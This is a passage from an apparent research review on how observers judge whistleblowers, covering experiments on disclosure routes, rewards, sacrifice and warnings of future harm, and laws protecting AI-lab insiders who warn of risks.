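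Brotzeller and colleagues also compared silence with the three disclosures taken together. They had registered two opposite hypotheses, since disclosure might make Bauer look principled or hostile. Disclosure did both, but overall it raised the character rating by about 0.96 points. The increase in perceived duty accounted for about 0.68 of those points, while suspicion of a wish to harm lowered the rating by about 0.12.

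### Do inferred motives cause the judgment?

The route of disclosure caused the 1.04-point difference in Study 3, but how much of that difference each motive explains is less certain. The researchers measured the inferred motives but did not vary them, so participants may have disliked the newspaper disclosure first and inferred the motives afterward.

Another problem with the result for duty is that the two sets of questions overlap. Participants rated whether Bauer "wanted to act in accordance with moral values", and also whether Bauer was principled, just and fair. Few people would say yes to one and no to the other. The duty and character ratings had a correlation of 0.78 across Study 3, and some of the 0.44 points may reflect one general impression that the researchers measured twice. Brotzeller and colleagues acknowledge that both scales concern morality and that participants knew nothing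 else about Bauer. They expect a weaker link in real cases, where observers know more about the whistleblower.

The character scale also averages 16 traits, including "loyal", "forgiving" and "cooperative" alongside "honest" and "trustworthy". Observers in the studies by Berry, Silver and Shaw judged loyalty and morality separately, so part of the press penalty could reflect a belief that Bauer is a poor teammate, and the average would hide that.

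There is better evidence that suspected malice affects judgments. In the studies that Kellogg Insight describes, the disliked coworker gave observers a reason to suspect a grudge before they judged, and the moral credit for reporting disappeared. Atkinson and colleagues, citing Richardson and McGlynn, likewise say that people are more likely to see a whistleblower as a hero when the motives are altruistic rather than selfish or mixed.

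A stronger test would vary both the motive and the route. Brotzeller and colleagues suggest first describing the whistleblower as having a reputation for being caring or selfish. If Bauer, described as caring, still lost a full point by choosing the newspaper over the regulator, inferred motives would explain less of the penalty than Study 3 implies. If the penalty nearly vanished, the case for inferred motives as the explanation would be much stronger.

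### Whose judgment, and of what wrongdoing

All three studies relied on German volunteers. Participants in Study 2 came from a university mailing list and the website of a popular psychology magazine. Their average age was 34, and 30 percent were students. Participants in Study 3 were 49 on average, and about two thirds were women. Random assignment makes the comparison between routes fair within each study, but the penalty for going to the press could be larger or smaller in the general population.

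Wu and Dreher did, however, find that participants in Study 3 rated Bauer's sense of duty 0.34 points lower than those in Study 2, after accounting for the route of disclosure. In Study 2 the story described a recent event, whereas participants in Study 3 had supposedly heard about it some time afterwards. People may see less duty in a disclosure they hear about secondhand, which is how most of the public learns of disclosures. But the participants in Study 3 were also older and came from a different source, so the comparison cannot show which of these differences explains the lower ratings.

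Study 3 also had a technical weakness. To check that the versions differed as intended, the researchers asked participants how likely the compliance department, the authorities and a newspaper were to take action. Only one of the three questions produced the expected pattern. The researchers blame confusing wording, which is plausible because similar questions had worked in Study 2 and participants reacted very differently to the four versions.

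A bigger obstacle to applying the results to the public is that every version of the story asked participants to imagine working with both doctors. A newspaper report about fraud at the hospital could embarrass everyone on the team. Given what Pacilli and colleagues found about observers with a stake in the accused group, the ratings in Studies 2 and 3 may be closer to those of colleagues than strangers, who might object less to disclosure through a newspaper.

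The story also made going to the press look unnecessary. One physician had cheated an insurer, and nothing suggested that the compliance department was involved or would ignore a complaint. No patient was in danger, so publicity could shame Dr Schmitt but did not warn anyone who needed to act. Marta's company, however, has already sold the faulty heaters. A newspaper could tell customers to switch them off that evening, and readers might see her choice as an attempt to protect people. The situation is different again for an insider who accuses top management, because the compliance office may answer to the people she is accusing.

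Other experiments support only part of the ranking. In another study by Berry and colleagues, future human resources professionals judged an employee who turned in a friend as more moral and more hirable than one who kept quiet, but the study did not test disclosure to a newspaper. The evidence that observers judge whistleblowers much less favorably for going to the press comes from one research team, using one story about hospital billing.

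### Going to the press after a failed internal report

Dr Bauer went straight to the newspaper, but many real whistleblowers try other routes first. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026), half of the whistleblowers first disclosed inside the organization and half outside, but at least 83 percent made their last disclosure outside. *Whistleblowing in financial practice*, a review of research on the financial industry, concludes that most whistleblowing begins internally and often stalls because the organization responds badly. According to IZA World of Labor, some countries' laws require people to report internally first.

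No published experiment seems to compare how observers judge a whistleblower who goes straight to the press with how they judge one who goes to the press after the employer has ignored a report. Brotzeller and colleagues suggest this comparison for future research. It is probably the most important gap in the evidence on disclosure routes for anyone deciding whether to speak to a reporter.

In the closest experiments, participants say what they would do themselves. The Swedish politicians in Dawson's study became considerably more willing to approach an outside authority or a journalist after imagining that their party had ignored an internal report. *Reporting Misconduct of a Coworker to Protect a Patient* uses a longer sequence with nurses and nursing students. In one of its stories, the director of a children's unit plans to spend the money for a play corner on luxury fittings for her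 own office. Participants say how likely they would be to try to persuade her, then tell someone with power at the center, then approach the Nurses' Association, and finally contact the media. Each question assumes that the earlier steps were not taken or failed.

These designs treat the press as a last resort, and Dawson's results suggest that people find going to the press easier to justify when other routes have failed. But someone who would go to a journalist after being ignored might still think badly of another person who did. Observers may also doubt that the whistleblower gave the organization a fair chance, a doubt that doesn't arise when people imagine their own efforts.

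In Study 3, Bauer scored only 0.20 points lower when reporting to the regulator than when reporting internally, although going to the regulator also meant bypassing the hospital's compliance department. This is indirect evidence that bypassing the employer cannot by itself explain much of the press penalty. Participants may have objected to Bauer bypassing both the employer and the authorities, or to the publicity itself. An earlier internal report would address only part of the first objection, and an earlier report to the regulator might address more of it.

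If the links between perceived motives and character ratings are causal, the mediation figures allow a rough estimate of how much approval a whistleblower could recover by trying internal channels first. If reading about an ignored internal report made participants see as much duty in the Bauer who went to the press as in the one who went to the regulator, the press rating would rise by 0.44 points, from 2.83 to 3.27. If the ignored report removed the difference in all four motives, the rating would reach 3.61, which would recover much of the lost approval but still be 0.26 points below the regulator version.

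An ignored report could also hurt the whistleblower's image, because it gives the whistleblower a reason to be angry. Observers who learn that managers dismissed the complaint may decide that the newspaper story was revenge. They could then infer both a stronger sense of duty and a stronger wish to harm, which would have opposite effects on the character rating. The rating might depend on details such as how long the whistleblower waited and whether managers had retaliated.

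An experiment could settle much of this by comparing three versions of the story. Bauer would go to the press immediately in the first, after the compliance department ignored a report in the second, and after both the department and the regulator ignored reports in the third. The experiment would need about 180 readers per version, roughly as many as in Study 3, to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points.

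Language models are poor substitutes for human participants on this point, though they would be cheaper. Wu and Dreher gave the hospital story to five models, 200 times for each version, with instructions to answer as people of the same ages and genders as the human participants. With the wording from Study 3, the models rated Bauer's moral character between 3.70 and 4.56 when Bauer went to the press, while people rated it 2.83. Four of the five models rated going to the press at least 1.28 points above staying silent, compared with a difference of 0.19 in people's ratings.

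Wu and Shi found a similar bias in newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, which attributed less malice and more concern for others to a whistleblower than people did. They also asked Gemma 4 12B, a smaller model from Google, to explain Stephan's behavior in the insurance story. It mentioned a wish to harm in at most 1 percent of its answers to the original story, compared with 8.5 to 16.3 percent of human participants' answers. When an added sentence gave Stephan a grudge, the model mentioned that motive in 55 to 93 percent of its answers.

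## Experiments on money, self-interest and personal sacrifice

Dr Bauer, the physician in the hospital story, did not obviously stand to profit from reporting the fraud, and the story mentioned no personal sacrifice. Real whistleblowers sometimes collect millions of dollars and sometimes lose their careers. Researchers have studied the gains much more thoroughly than the losses.

### Self-interest and the "whistleblower" label

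*Public Perceptions of Whistleblowing* (Heumann, Friedes and colleagues, 2016) combined a statewide opinion poll with a laboratory experiment. In the experiment, participants read about an employee's protest in several stages, said whether they supported it, and decided whether the employee was a whistleblower. They were less likely to call a self-interested employee a whistleblower, because the employee's motives seemed less pure. The experiment also randomly varied the employee's gender, the subject of the protest, and whether the job was in government or business, but none of these significantly affected support or use of the label.

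People who don't call someone a whistleblower may still approve of what that person did. Someone could be glad that Marta exposed the faulty heaters but feel that "whistleblower" is too noble a word for a person who hoped to gain from it. That standard is stricter than Near and Miceli's or the European Union directive's.

*Constructing the Heroic Whistleblower* (Richardson and McGlynn, 2021) reports that support in the same study fell as the employee moved from internal to outside recipients. It also cites a 2017 study by Brown that found internal reports more popular than disclosures to the news media. The preference for internal reporting is therefore not unique to the German experiments, although support for a protest is a different measure from a judgment of moral character.

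### How reward programs work

Under the US False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company on the government's behalf for defrauding it. The company may have to pay three times the loss plus a penalty, and the person who sued receives 15 to 30 percent of the money collected, according to Ethics Sage's *What Motivates Someone to Blow the Whistle*. Suppose Marta's company had used false test results to sell heaters to the army, and a court put the loss at $10 million. The company would owe $30 million in damages, and Marta would receive between $4.5 million and $9 million. Sherry Hunt, who exposed mortgage fraud at Citigroup, was awarded $30 million of a $158 million settlement, or about 19 percent, according to Latson's *For Whom The Whistle Blows*.

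The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created a similar program for violations of securities law. A whistleblower gives information to the Securities and Exchange Commission, without having to sue anyone, and can receive 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects if these exceed $1 million. The commission also protects the whistleblower's identity, which a False Claims Act lawsuit exposes.

Rewards seem to produce more reports. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, cite an analysis of American corporate fraud in which employees uncovered 41 percent of cases where they could receive a reward under the False Claims Act and 14 percent of cases where they could not. But British financial regulators opposed rewards in 2014, arguing that there was no evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of disclosures.

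The worry that money corrupts informers is much older. In 695, King Wihtred of Kent promised half the fine to anyone who reported a person for working on the Sabbath. England later phased out laws of this kind, partly because some informers had lied or entrapped people to get their share. Duane Windsor, a management professor whom Latson interviewed, says people commonly see rewarded reporting as "somewhat less noble or even mercenary", but he disagrees because a tip can be useful whatever the motive.

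Payment might also change how whistleblowers see themselves. Motivational crowding is the theory that an outside incentive can displace a person's desire to do the right thing. Berger, Perreault and Wainberg (2017) tested this theory in *Hijacking the Moral Imperative*, using a hypothetical breach of a government contract. People were more willing to report when they could expect a reward. But when they heard about a reward program and the fraud was too small to qualify, they were less willing than people who had heard nothing about rewards. The mention of money seems to have led them to treat a moral question as a financial one and decide that reporting wasn't worthwhile.

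### A laboratory test of pay and public judgment

Butler and colleagues tested whether paying whistleblowers undermines the prospect of public approval. They assigned 471 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to three-person firms or to the public. Each firm first did team tasks meant to create loyalty. One member then became the manager, who could "break the law" to double the firm's shared fund, which cost each of the six members of the public in the session $1. The other two members were employees, who said in advance whether they would report a manager who did this. Reporting cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7, and the public did not get its money back.

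The researchers varied three conditions between sessions:

- **Reward:** in some sessions, an employee who reported received $5, which turned the loss of $2.50 into a gain of $2.50.
- **Social judgment:** in some sessions, members of the public could send the whistleblower a smiling, neutral or frowning face, and employees knew this before they decided.
- **Visible harm:** in some sessions, members of the public knew that the manager's lawbreaking cost them money. In the others they knew only that managers could break the law.

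| Share of employees willing to report | No reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden harm, no social judgment | 19% | 59% |
| Hidden harm, social judgment | 9% | 40% |
| Visible harm, no social judgment | 23% | 21% |
| Visible harm, social judgment | 18% | 57% |

Rewards raised willingness to report by 31 to 40 percentage points in three of the four situations. When the harm was visible, adding social judgment raised willingness from 21 to 57 percent among employees who were offered a reward, but made no reliable difference among those who were not. The researchers had suspected that the prospect of public approval would instead motivate employees less when they were also being paid, because they would fear looking greedy.

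The exception is the situation with visible harm and no social judgment, where the reward had no effect. Butler and colleagues suggest that the reward may have displaced the employees' own moral reasons for reporting, which would be a different kind of crowding out from the one they set out to test. They acknowledge that this is speculation.

Averaged over sessions with and without rewards, social judgment lowered willingness to report by about 16 percentage points when the harm was hidden from the public and raised it by about 16 points when the public knew about it. A plausible reason is that employees expected gratitude from people who knew they had lost money, and expected everyone else to see them as disloyal. But the increase came entirely from the sessions with rewards, and each figure in the table is based on only 20 to 34 employees. An earlier version of the paper, Butler, Serra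 and Spagnolo (2017), also reported that only left-leaning participants responded to the prospect of being judged, and the pattern recurred at a university with mostly right-leaning students.

All of this concerns employees' expectations of public opinion. The faces are evidence of the public's actual views, and they give little support to the worry about payment.

| Faces chosen by members of the public | Smiling | Frowning |
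|---|---|---|
| Hidden harm, unpaid whistleblower | 72% | 11% |
| Hidden harm, paid whistleblower | 78% | 0% |
| Visible harm, unpaid whistleblower | 39% | 6% |
| Visible harm, paid whistleblower | 63% | 0% |

The remaining members of the public chose a neutral face or sent nothing. With only 78 people choosing, the apparent advantage of paid whistleblowers could easily be chance. Still, none of the 42 people judging a paid whistleblower sent a frowning face, which would be unlikely if payment made whistleblowers look much worse. The researchers suggest that observers may take an official reward as a sign that reporting is the right thing to do.

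The public sent fewer smiles when it knew about its losses, so employees who expected more gratitude for exposing visible harm were wrong. The public may have blamed everyone in the firm, including the whistleblower, or people may have used the faces to complain about losing money. If the second explanation is correct, the faces are a poor measure of approval.

After the game, participants judged four real cases. They found whistleblowing most acceptable at Tenet, a health care company, where there was a financial reward, and least acceptable at Enron, where there was none. The cases also differ in the type of wrongdoing and how visible the harm was, so the comparison is only weak evidence about the effect of money.

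### Working beside a paid whistleblower

Coworkers may react differently from the public. *Who Gets Stitches* (Sommerfeldt, 2021) asked 227 business students to imagine installing sprinklers for a landscaping company with three colleagues, David, Kevin and John. The company removed David after someone in the group reported his misconduct. Some students learned that Kevin had reported him, while others did not learn who had. Some read that the company paid $300 for such reports, and others that it paid nothing. The students then divided the remaining 30 hours of work between working with Kevin, with John and alone.

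Students who knew that Kevin had reported David without a reward chose to spend 9.3 hours with Kevin and 12.3 with John, who had not seen the misconduct. When Kevin had received $300 for reporting, students chose to spend 7.8 hours with him. The reward made no difference when students did not know who the whistleblower was.

Students also rated Kevin's selfishness on an 11-point scale, and the reward raised the average from 5.1 to 6.3. Sommerfeldt concludes that perceived selfishness fully explained the effect of the reward, which in this kind of analysis means that the unexplained part was too small to distinguish from zero. But perceived selfishness accounted for only an estimated 0.78 of the 1.52 hours, or about half.

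This fits research on other good deeds. In studies that Sommerfeldt reviews, observers thought people were more selfish if they received a reward for acts such as donating blood, and less sincere if they were paid to collect for charity. In one study, people who benefited both themselves and a charity seemed less moral than people who benefited only themselves.

Evidence on whistleblowers' motives, as distinct from payment, is less consistent. Richardson and McGlynn describe a 2019 study of university alumni and of fraternity and sorority members. The members found altruistic whistleblowers more likeable, legitimate and credible than selfish ones, but the summary includes no such result for the alumni. Both groups preferred whistleblowers who had only witnessed the wrongdoing to those who had taken part in it.

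Companies might avoid some of the suspicion of paid whistleblowers by offering rewards that benefit other people. Kelly, Lennard and Tian found that such rewards encouraged reporting and were no less motivating than cash. They also found weak evidence that these rewards worked by making reporting seem more moral, which cash did not do. The study measured willingness to report, not whether coworkers would think better of a whistleblower whose reward went to charity.

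### Does sacrifice make a hero?

Whistleblowers might look sincere if they lose something by reporting, just as a reward can make them look selfish. Marta could hardly have reported the heaters for personal gain if she knew that doing so would end her career. Atkinson and colleagues note that people commonly call someone a hero for taking a personal risk to protect others. Richardson and McGlynn likewise propose high risk as one of five marks of a heroic whistleblower, along with an altruistic motive, no part in the wrongdoing, a disclosure that led to change, and a willingness to do it again.

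They illustrated these marks with interviews with 32 whistleblowers, mostly from college sports and public education. One, whom they call Glen, was passed over for promotion after reporting wrongdoing and said he had acted over "a basic fairness issue". Some interviewees suffered for reporting and described their motives as unselfish, but no observers rated them, so the interviews cannot show whether observers admire such whistleblowers more.

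One part of the proposal also conflicts with experimental results. Richardson and McGlynn treat disclosure outside the organization as riskier, which implies that it should look more heroic, but participants in the hospital experiment thought much less of Bauer for going to a newspaper. Either they did not think about the risk to Bauer, which the story never mentioned, or their suspicion of malice outweighed any credit they gave for courage.

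Joseph (2018), in *National Security Whistleblowing*, argues that harsh punishment can encourage honest whistleblowing about national security, where outsiders have great difficulty checking allegations. People with weak or invented complaints have little reason to risk prison, so those who still come forward are more likely to be sincere, though not necessarily correct. Observers who reasoned this way would trust a whistleblower more for accepting that risk, but they might also take prosecution as a sign that the disclosure was criminal or harmful.

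Butler and colleagues' laboratory game offers a small test of sacrifice, although they did not design it for that purpose. Every member of the public knew that an unpaid whistleblower lost $2.50 by reporting and that a paid one made a net gain. Across the sessions with hidden and visible harm combined, 56 percent sent a smile to the unpaid whistleblower and 69 percent to the paid one. These results show no sign that sacrifice increased approval, but losing $2.50 is hardly comparable to losing a job.

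The evidence that sacrifice makes people see whistleblowers as heroes is weak. To test it properly, researchers would have to show observers the same disclosure and vary only what the whistleblower lost by making it and whether she expected the loss. If she expected to keep her job and was fired anyway, her dismissal may earn sympathy, but observers can't learn from it why she spoke. Giving up pay should be a clearer signal of motive than being fired, since it can be a deliberate choice, as when an employee of an AI lab gives up equity in order to speak freely.

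### Why self-interest mattered so little in the hospital experiment

The results on payment seem to contradict the hospital experiment, in which perceived self-interest explained almost none of the press penalty. Both can be true if self-interest lowers observers' opinion of a whistleblower mainly by making them doubt the whistleblower's sense of duty.

Suppose Marta receives an award, and observers rate her self-interest 1.5 points higher. If they still believe she acted from duty, the hospital experiment's figures predict that her character rating will fall by less than 0.02 points. If they decide she did it for the money and rate her sense of duty one point lower, the predicted drop is about a third of a point. A mediation analysis would attribute nearly all of that drop to the lower duty rating, even though the award caused it.

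Sommerfeldt's analysis cannot test this explanation because it included perceived selfishness but not the other motives. Students who thought Kevin selfish may also have thought him less principled or more malicious, so some of the effect attributed to perceived selfishness may have come from those beliefs.

The studies also measured different judgments, and payment might not affect them all equally. Heumann and colleagues asked whether an employee deserved a label, Sommerfeldt asked whom people wanted to work with, and the hospital experiment measured judgments of moral character.

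## Experiments on severity, and warnings of harm that has not yet happened

The colleague Dr Bauer exposed had overcharged an insurer, and the manager in the laboratory game cost each member of the public $1, so neither did much harm. People might judge a whistleblower differently when lives are at risk, as many AI lab insiders believe they are. But those insiders mostly warn of harm that may never happen, whereas the experiments on disclosure routes and rewards all concern wrongdoing that has already happened.

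### How severity changes support

Several experiments in a nationally representative survey of Americans varied the severity of public-sector wrongdoing and the drawbacks and benefits of reporting it. People generally supported public employees who exposed wrongdoing, but all three factors affected how strongly. Support was relatively low for reporting a supervisor who had put a hand on an employee's lower back, perhaps because some people considered this a minor offense.

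These results come from a national sample, so they are easier to apply to the public than those from Brotzeller and colleagues' German volunteers. But they concern support for disclosure, not judgments of moral character. The stories were also about government, and people may feel more entitled to know what their taxes pay for than what happens inside a private company.

The kind of wrongdoing may matter less than its severity. In a separate experiment with 1,940 municipal managers, half read a story about harassment and half read the same story with corruption instead. The two groups were equally accepting of whistleblowing, except that senior managers were less accepting when the story concerned harassment.

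How someone describes the harm also affects employees' willingness to report it. *The power of framing* (2023) tested this with civil servants in a major European city. Some read about the good that reporting does and others about the damage that silence does, either to the community's finances or to their own psychological health. According to a summary of the experiment in the Brechner Freedom of Information Project's *Study* (2025), the 716 participants were Italian, and the most effective message was about the tax money that the community loses when nobody reports. This fits prospect theory, in which people give more weight to losses than to equal gains. The experiment measured willingness to report, so it is only weak evidence that observers, too, might be more sympathetic to a whistleblower who explains the harm that silence would have caused.

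The stories in all these studies presented the wrongdoing as fact, so someone who read that a supervisor touched an employee didn't have to wonder whether it happened. An AI lab insider who warns that a model could help terrorists build a weapon is describing a far more severe harm, but observers have to judge how likely it is, and they may give its severity much less weight if they doubt the prediction.

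### What is different about a warning

Suppose again that the test records in Marta's department are accurate, but she calculates that the valves may crack in the first hard winter. A journalist could check a claim of falsified records by comparing the originals with the altered copies, but Marta has only a calculation, which other engineers may dispute. She cannot point to an injured customer, and the company may have broken no law. If managers replace the valves because of her warning, there will be no accident to prove her right.

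A numerical example shows how badly this can distort her reputation. Suppose the valves have a 5 percent chance of cracking, a recall would cost $2 million, and an accident would do $100 million of damage, with deaths and injuries converted into money for simplicity. The expected loss from doing nothing is 0.05 × $100 million = $5 million, which is more than the recall would cost, so Marta is right to call for it. But if 100 engineers gave equally sound warnings about 100 different products and every company ignored them, about 95 of the engineers would see no accident.

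A winter without an accident should barely change anyone's opinion of Marta. Suppose Owen thinks she is equally likely to be a careful engineer, in which case the risk really is 5 percent, or an alarmist, in which case it is 0.1 percent. After a winter without an accident, the probability that she is careful falls only from 50 percent to (0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.999), or about 49 percent. If the valves do crack, it rises to 98 percent, so an accident would be strong evidence in her favor.

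The same arithmetic applies to a series of warnings. If ten insiders each warn of an unrelated 5 percent risk, the chance that none of the ten disasters happens is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent. In that case, all ten insiders could appear to have been wrong even if each had estimated the risk correctly.

### Outcome bias, near misses and false alarms

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its outcome rather than by what the person knew at the time. In experiments published in 1988, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked students to judge decisions such as a surgeon's choice to perform a heart operation that kills 8 percent of patients. The students rated the decision higher when the patient lived than when he died, although the surgeon knew the same facts in both versions. When asked, students said that outcomes should not count, but outcomes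 still affected their ratings. People with this bias would think Marta wise if the valves cracked and rash if they held.

Good luck can also make the company's decisions look better than they were. In 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley described an experiment about Chris, a fictional manager of an unmanned space mission who had skipped a review and left a possible design flaw uninvestigated. In one version the mission went smoothly, in another the flaw caused a problem and the spacecraft survived only because of the chance position of the sun, and in a third the spacecraft was lost. Participants rated Chris about as highly after the lucky escape as after the smooth mission, and much lower after the loss. If Marta's heaters get through a cold winter with a few hairline cracks, many people may conclude that her managers were right to ignore her.

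However, people's response to a near miss depends on how it is described. Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found in 2012 that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen became less willing to protect themselves. This complacency weakened when the description stressed that disaster had almost happened. Marta would therefore do better to show people the cracked valves than to tell them that nobody was hurt.

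Fiery Cushman reported in 2008 that people judge how wrong an act is mainly by what the person intended or believed, but give more weight to the resulting harm when deciding how much punishment is deserved. Observers could therefore agree with Marta that selling the heaters was wrong, but see no reason to punish anyone while the valves hold, and so think her disclosure achieved little.

Repeated false alarms can make people less likely to heed later warnings. In a 2009 analysis of American tornadoes, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found more deaths in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12 to 29 percent more deaths, presumably because people had stopped taking shelter. In a 2015 experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, participants used temperature forecasts to decide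 whether to treat icy roads. More false alarms made them less likely to follow advice, but a modest reduction in false alarms barely helped. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast increased compliance and improved decisions.

This suggests that Marta should say "5 percent" rather than "these heaters will kill people", since a winter without deaths would not contradict a 5 percent forecast. The comparison with weather is imperfect because forecasters issue many warnings, so people can learn how reliable they are, while most whistleblowers speak up once. Marta's figure would also come from her own calculation, so a skeptic could dismiss it as a guess.

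None of these experiments involved a whistleblower, and no published study seems to directly compare how observers judge people who warn of future harm and people who expose past wrongdoing. It is unclear which group they would judge more favorably. A warning is harder to verify and easier to dismiss as alarmism, but publicity can still prevent the harm, which might reduce the penalty for going to the press. A comparison would have to keep the whistleblower, the reporting route and the possible number of victims the same, and have some participants judge the warning before they learned whether it came true.

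### The right to warn

AI lab insiders have argued that the law, too, treats warnings worse than reports of past wrongdoing. On June 4, 2024, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues asked AI companies in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* to let employees voice concerns about risk without retaliation. Thirteen people signed, six of them anonymously. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and two were from Google DeepMind.

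They argue that AI companies know a great deal about what their systems can do and where their safeguards are weak, but have only weak duties to share this information with governments and none to share it with the public. Until governments oversee them effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. Confidentiality agreements prevent employees from speaking to anyone except the company, which may be the source of the problem. They also consider ordinary whistleblower protections insufficient, because these "focus on illegal activity" and many of the risks are not yet regulated.

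The signatories asked companies to accept four principles:

- Companies would not use agreements that forbid criticism over risk, or take away financial benefits that a critic had already earned.
- They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization.
- They would let employees raise such concerns with those bodies and the public, provided that trade secrets stayed protected.
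- They would not retaliate against employees who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders, one of the signatories, defines a concern about risk as an argument that a system is causing harm now or could cause harm in the future. This definition gives a prediction the same standing as a report of existing harm. It is broad, since almost any technology could cause harm.

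In the fourth principle, the signatories concede that once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should try it first. Disclosure to the press would then come after the two routes that observers in the hospital experiment preferred. But the letter does not specify who decides whether a process is adequate, and an employee and a company could easily disagree.

### How laws define a reportable danger

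*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) illustrates a gap in whistleblower law with a hypothetical company. The company's safety tests show that its new model, after some manipulation, can carry out cyberattacks that would cause tens of millions of dollars of damage and cripple critical infrastructure. The company adds safeguards that employees think are easy to evade, publicly misrepresents the test results and releases the model. An employee then confidentially reports the tests to a government agency. It is unclear whether the company has broken any law, so if it fired the employee, a California law that protects only reports of legal violations might not help.

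Legislators have taken three approaches to such warnings.

| | California's SB 53 | Proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | European Union rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an insider can report | A specific and substantial danger resulting from a "catastrophic risk", or a violation of the act | Failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger", a violation of federal law, or a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI | A breach of the AI Act that has occurred or is very likely to occur |
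| Who can report | Employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors | A wide range of people with a work connection, including contractors and former workers |
| To whom | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone suitable in the company | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or someone suitable in the company | The company or an authority, and the public under certain conditions |
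| Status | In force since January 2026 | Not law | The whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets the highest threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

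The employee in Bullock and Arnold's example might not qualify. Tens of millions of dollars is far below $1 billion, although an attack on a hospital or power grid could injure more than 50 people. A cyberattack that a human hacker closely directed would not count either. But SB 53 also bars large developers from making false or misleading statements about whether they follow their own published safety framework. If the company had lied about that, the employee could report the lie even if the danger was too small.

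Few people at an AI company can use these protections. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists removing contractors among the changes made to address opposition to the bill. Winshell (2025) also reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer who happens to discover a danger while working on something else may therefore have no protection under the act. Whistleblower lawyers Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg call the threshold "prohibitively high" in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026). They also note that President Trump signed an order in December 2025 that aims to stop states from regulating AI.

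The proposed federal law would cover more dangers. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on May 15, 2025. It sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, and a whistleblower would need only a reasonable belief that the company failed to respond properly to a danger. An employee who won a retaliation case would get the job back and double the lost pay. In June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 1792* still listed the bill as in committee. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections that month as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress has to pass.

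In Europe, by contrast, the AI Act requires companies that build the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A company that skips the assessment breaks the law, so an insider can report it without proving that a disaster is likely. The EU's whistleblower directive also protects a person who goes straight to the public when a breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.

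Neither American text states how probable the harm has to be. A 5 percent chance of 1,000 deaths might well count as "material" or "substantial", but an employee would have to report it without knowing whether a court would agree. In Europe, a 5 percent chance of a future breach would clearly not be "very likely", but a 5 percent chance of disaster could be reportable if the company had a duty to assess that risk and did not.

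### Does a low bar protect mere disagreement?

The main objection to an easier standard is that it could protect employees who have simply lost an argument. Suppose an engineer wants three more months of testing before a model's release, and managers who have seen the same evidence decide that one month is enough. If the engineer then tells a regulator that the release is dangerous, it may be unclear whether this is whistleblowing or an attempt to get a different decision. Companies make many such decisions and could not function if every employee who disagreed with one treated it as a safety violation.

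American courts have faced this question because the law protects federal employees who report a "substantial and specific danger". Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, told *The Washington Post* in 2003 that a shortage of officers was making parks and a major road less safe. Her department fired her. The board that hears such cases treated her statements as one side of a debatable policy question, but in 2008 a federal appeals court ruled that this was the wrong test for a danger to public safety. The board had to consider how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. In 2010 the court ruled in her favor.

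Under that test, a disagreement about policy can also be a warning of danger if the danger is concrete enough. An engineer who says only that one month of testing feels too short would probably not qualify, but one who can show that the model helped testers plan an attack, and that the missing tests would have checked the safeguards, has a much better case. Sayidali and colleagues add that courts have not required employees to wait for a catastrophe before speaking.

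Bullock and Arnold take seriously the related objection that a very broad law could let disgruntled employees pass trade secrets to competitors. They think the federal bill avoids this because it covers only disclosures to officials or inside the company. They also expect that, "for better or worse", the bill would not protect reports of highly speculative future harms. That would exclude some baseless fears, but also some early warnings about technology that nobody yet understands well.

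Some experimental evidence supports caution. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) reports a laboratory experiment in which protecting whistleblowers led to more reports of misbehavior, as expected, but did not improve detection or deterrence as the paper's theory had predicted, partly because of claims without merit and less informative reports. Participants in such an experiment can eventually learn whether a report was true, but regulators and the public may never learn whether a warning of a 5 percent risk was accurate. The company can therefore keep describing the person who gave the warning as an employee who lost an argument.

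## Evidence on the whistleblower's rank, gender, expertise and anonymity

When observers cannot check a claim, they have to judge the person who made it. Psychologists who study persuasion usually divide a source's credibility into expertise (whether the person is in a position to know the truth) and trustworthiness (whether the person is likely to tell it). Marta may know exactly how valves crack but have a reason to exaggerate the risk, while the receptionist at her company may have no such reason but know nothing about valves.

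Seniority can make whistleblowers seem better informed but also make people doubt their motives. A department head who exposed false test results could explain who ordered them and why, but people would ask why he had allowed it and whether he was trying to shift the blame. A junior technician would have had no say in the decision, so she would have less to hide, but she might have seen one failed test and never heard that engineers fixed the fault and repeated the test.

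### Rank

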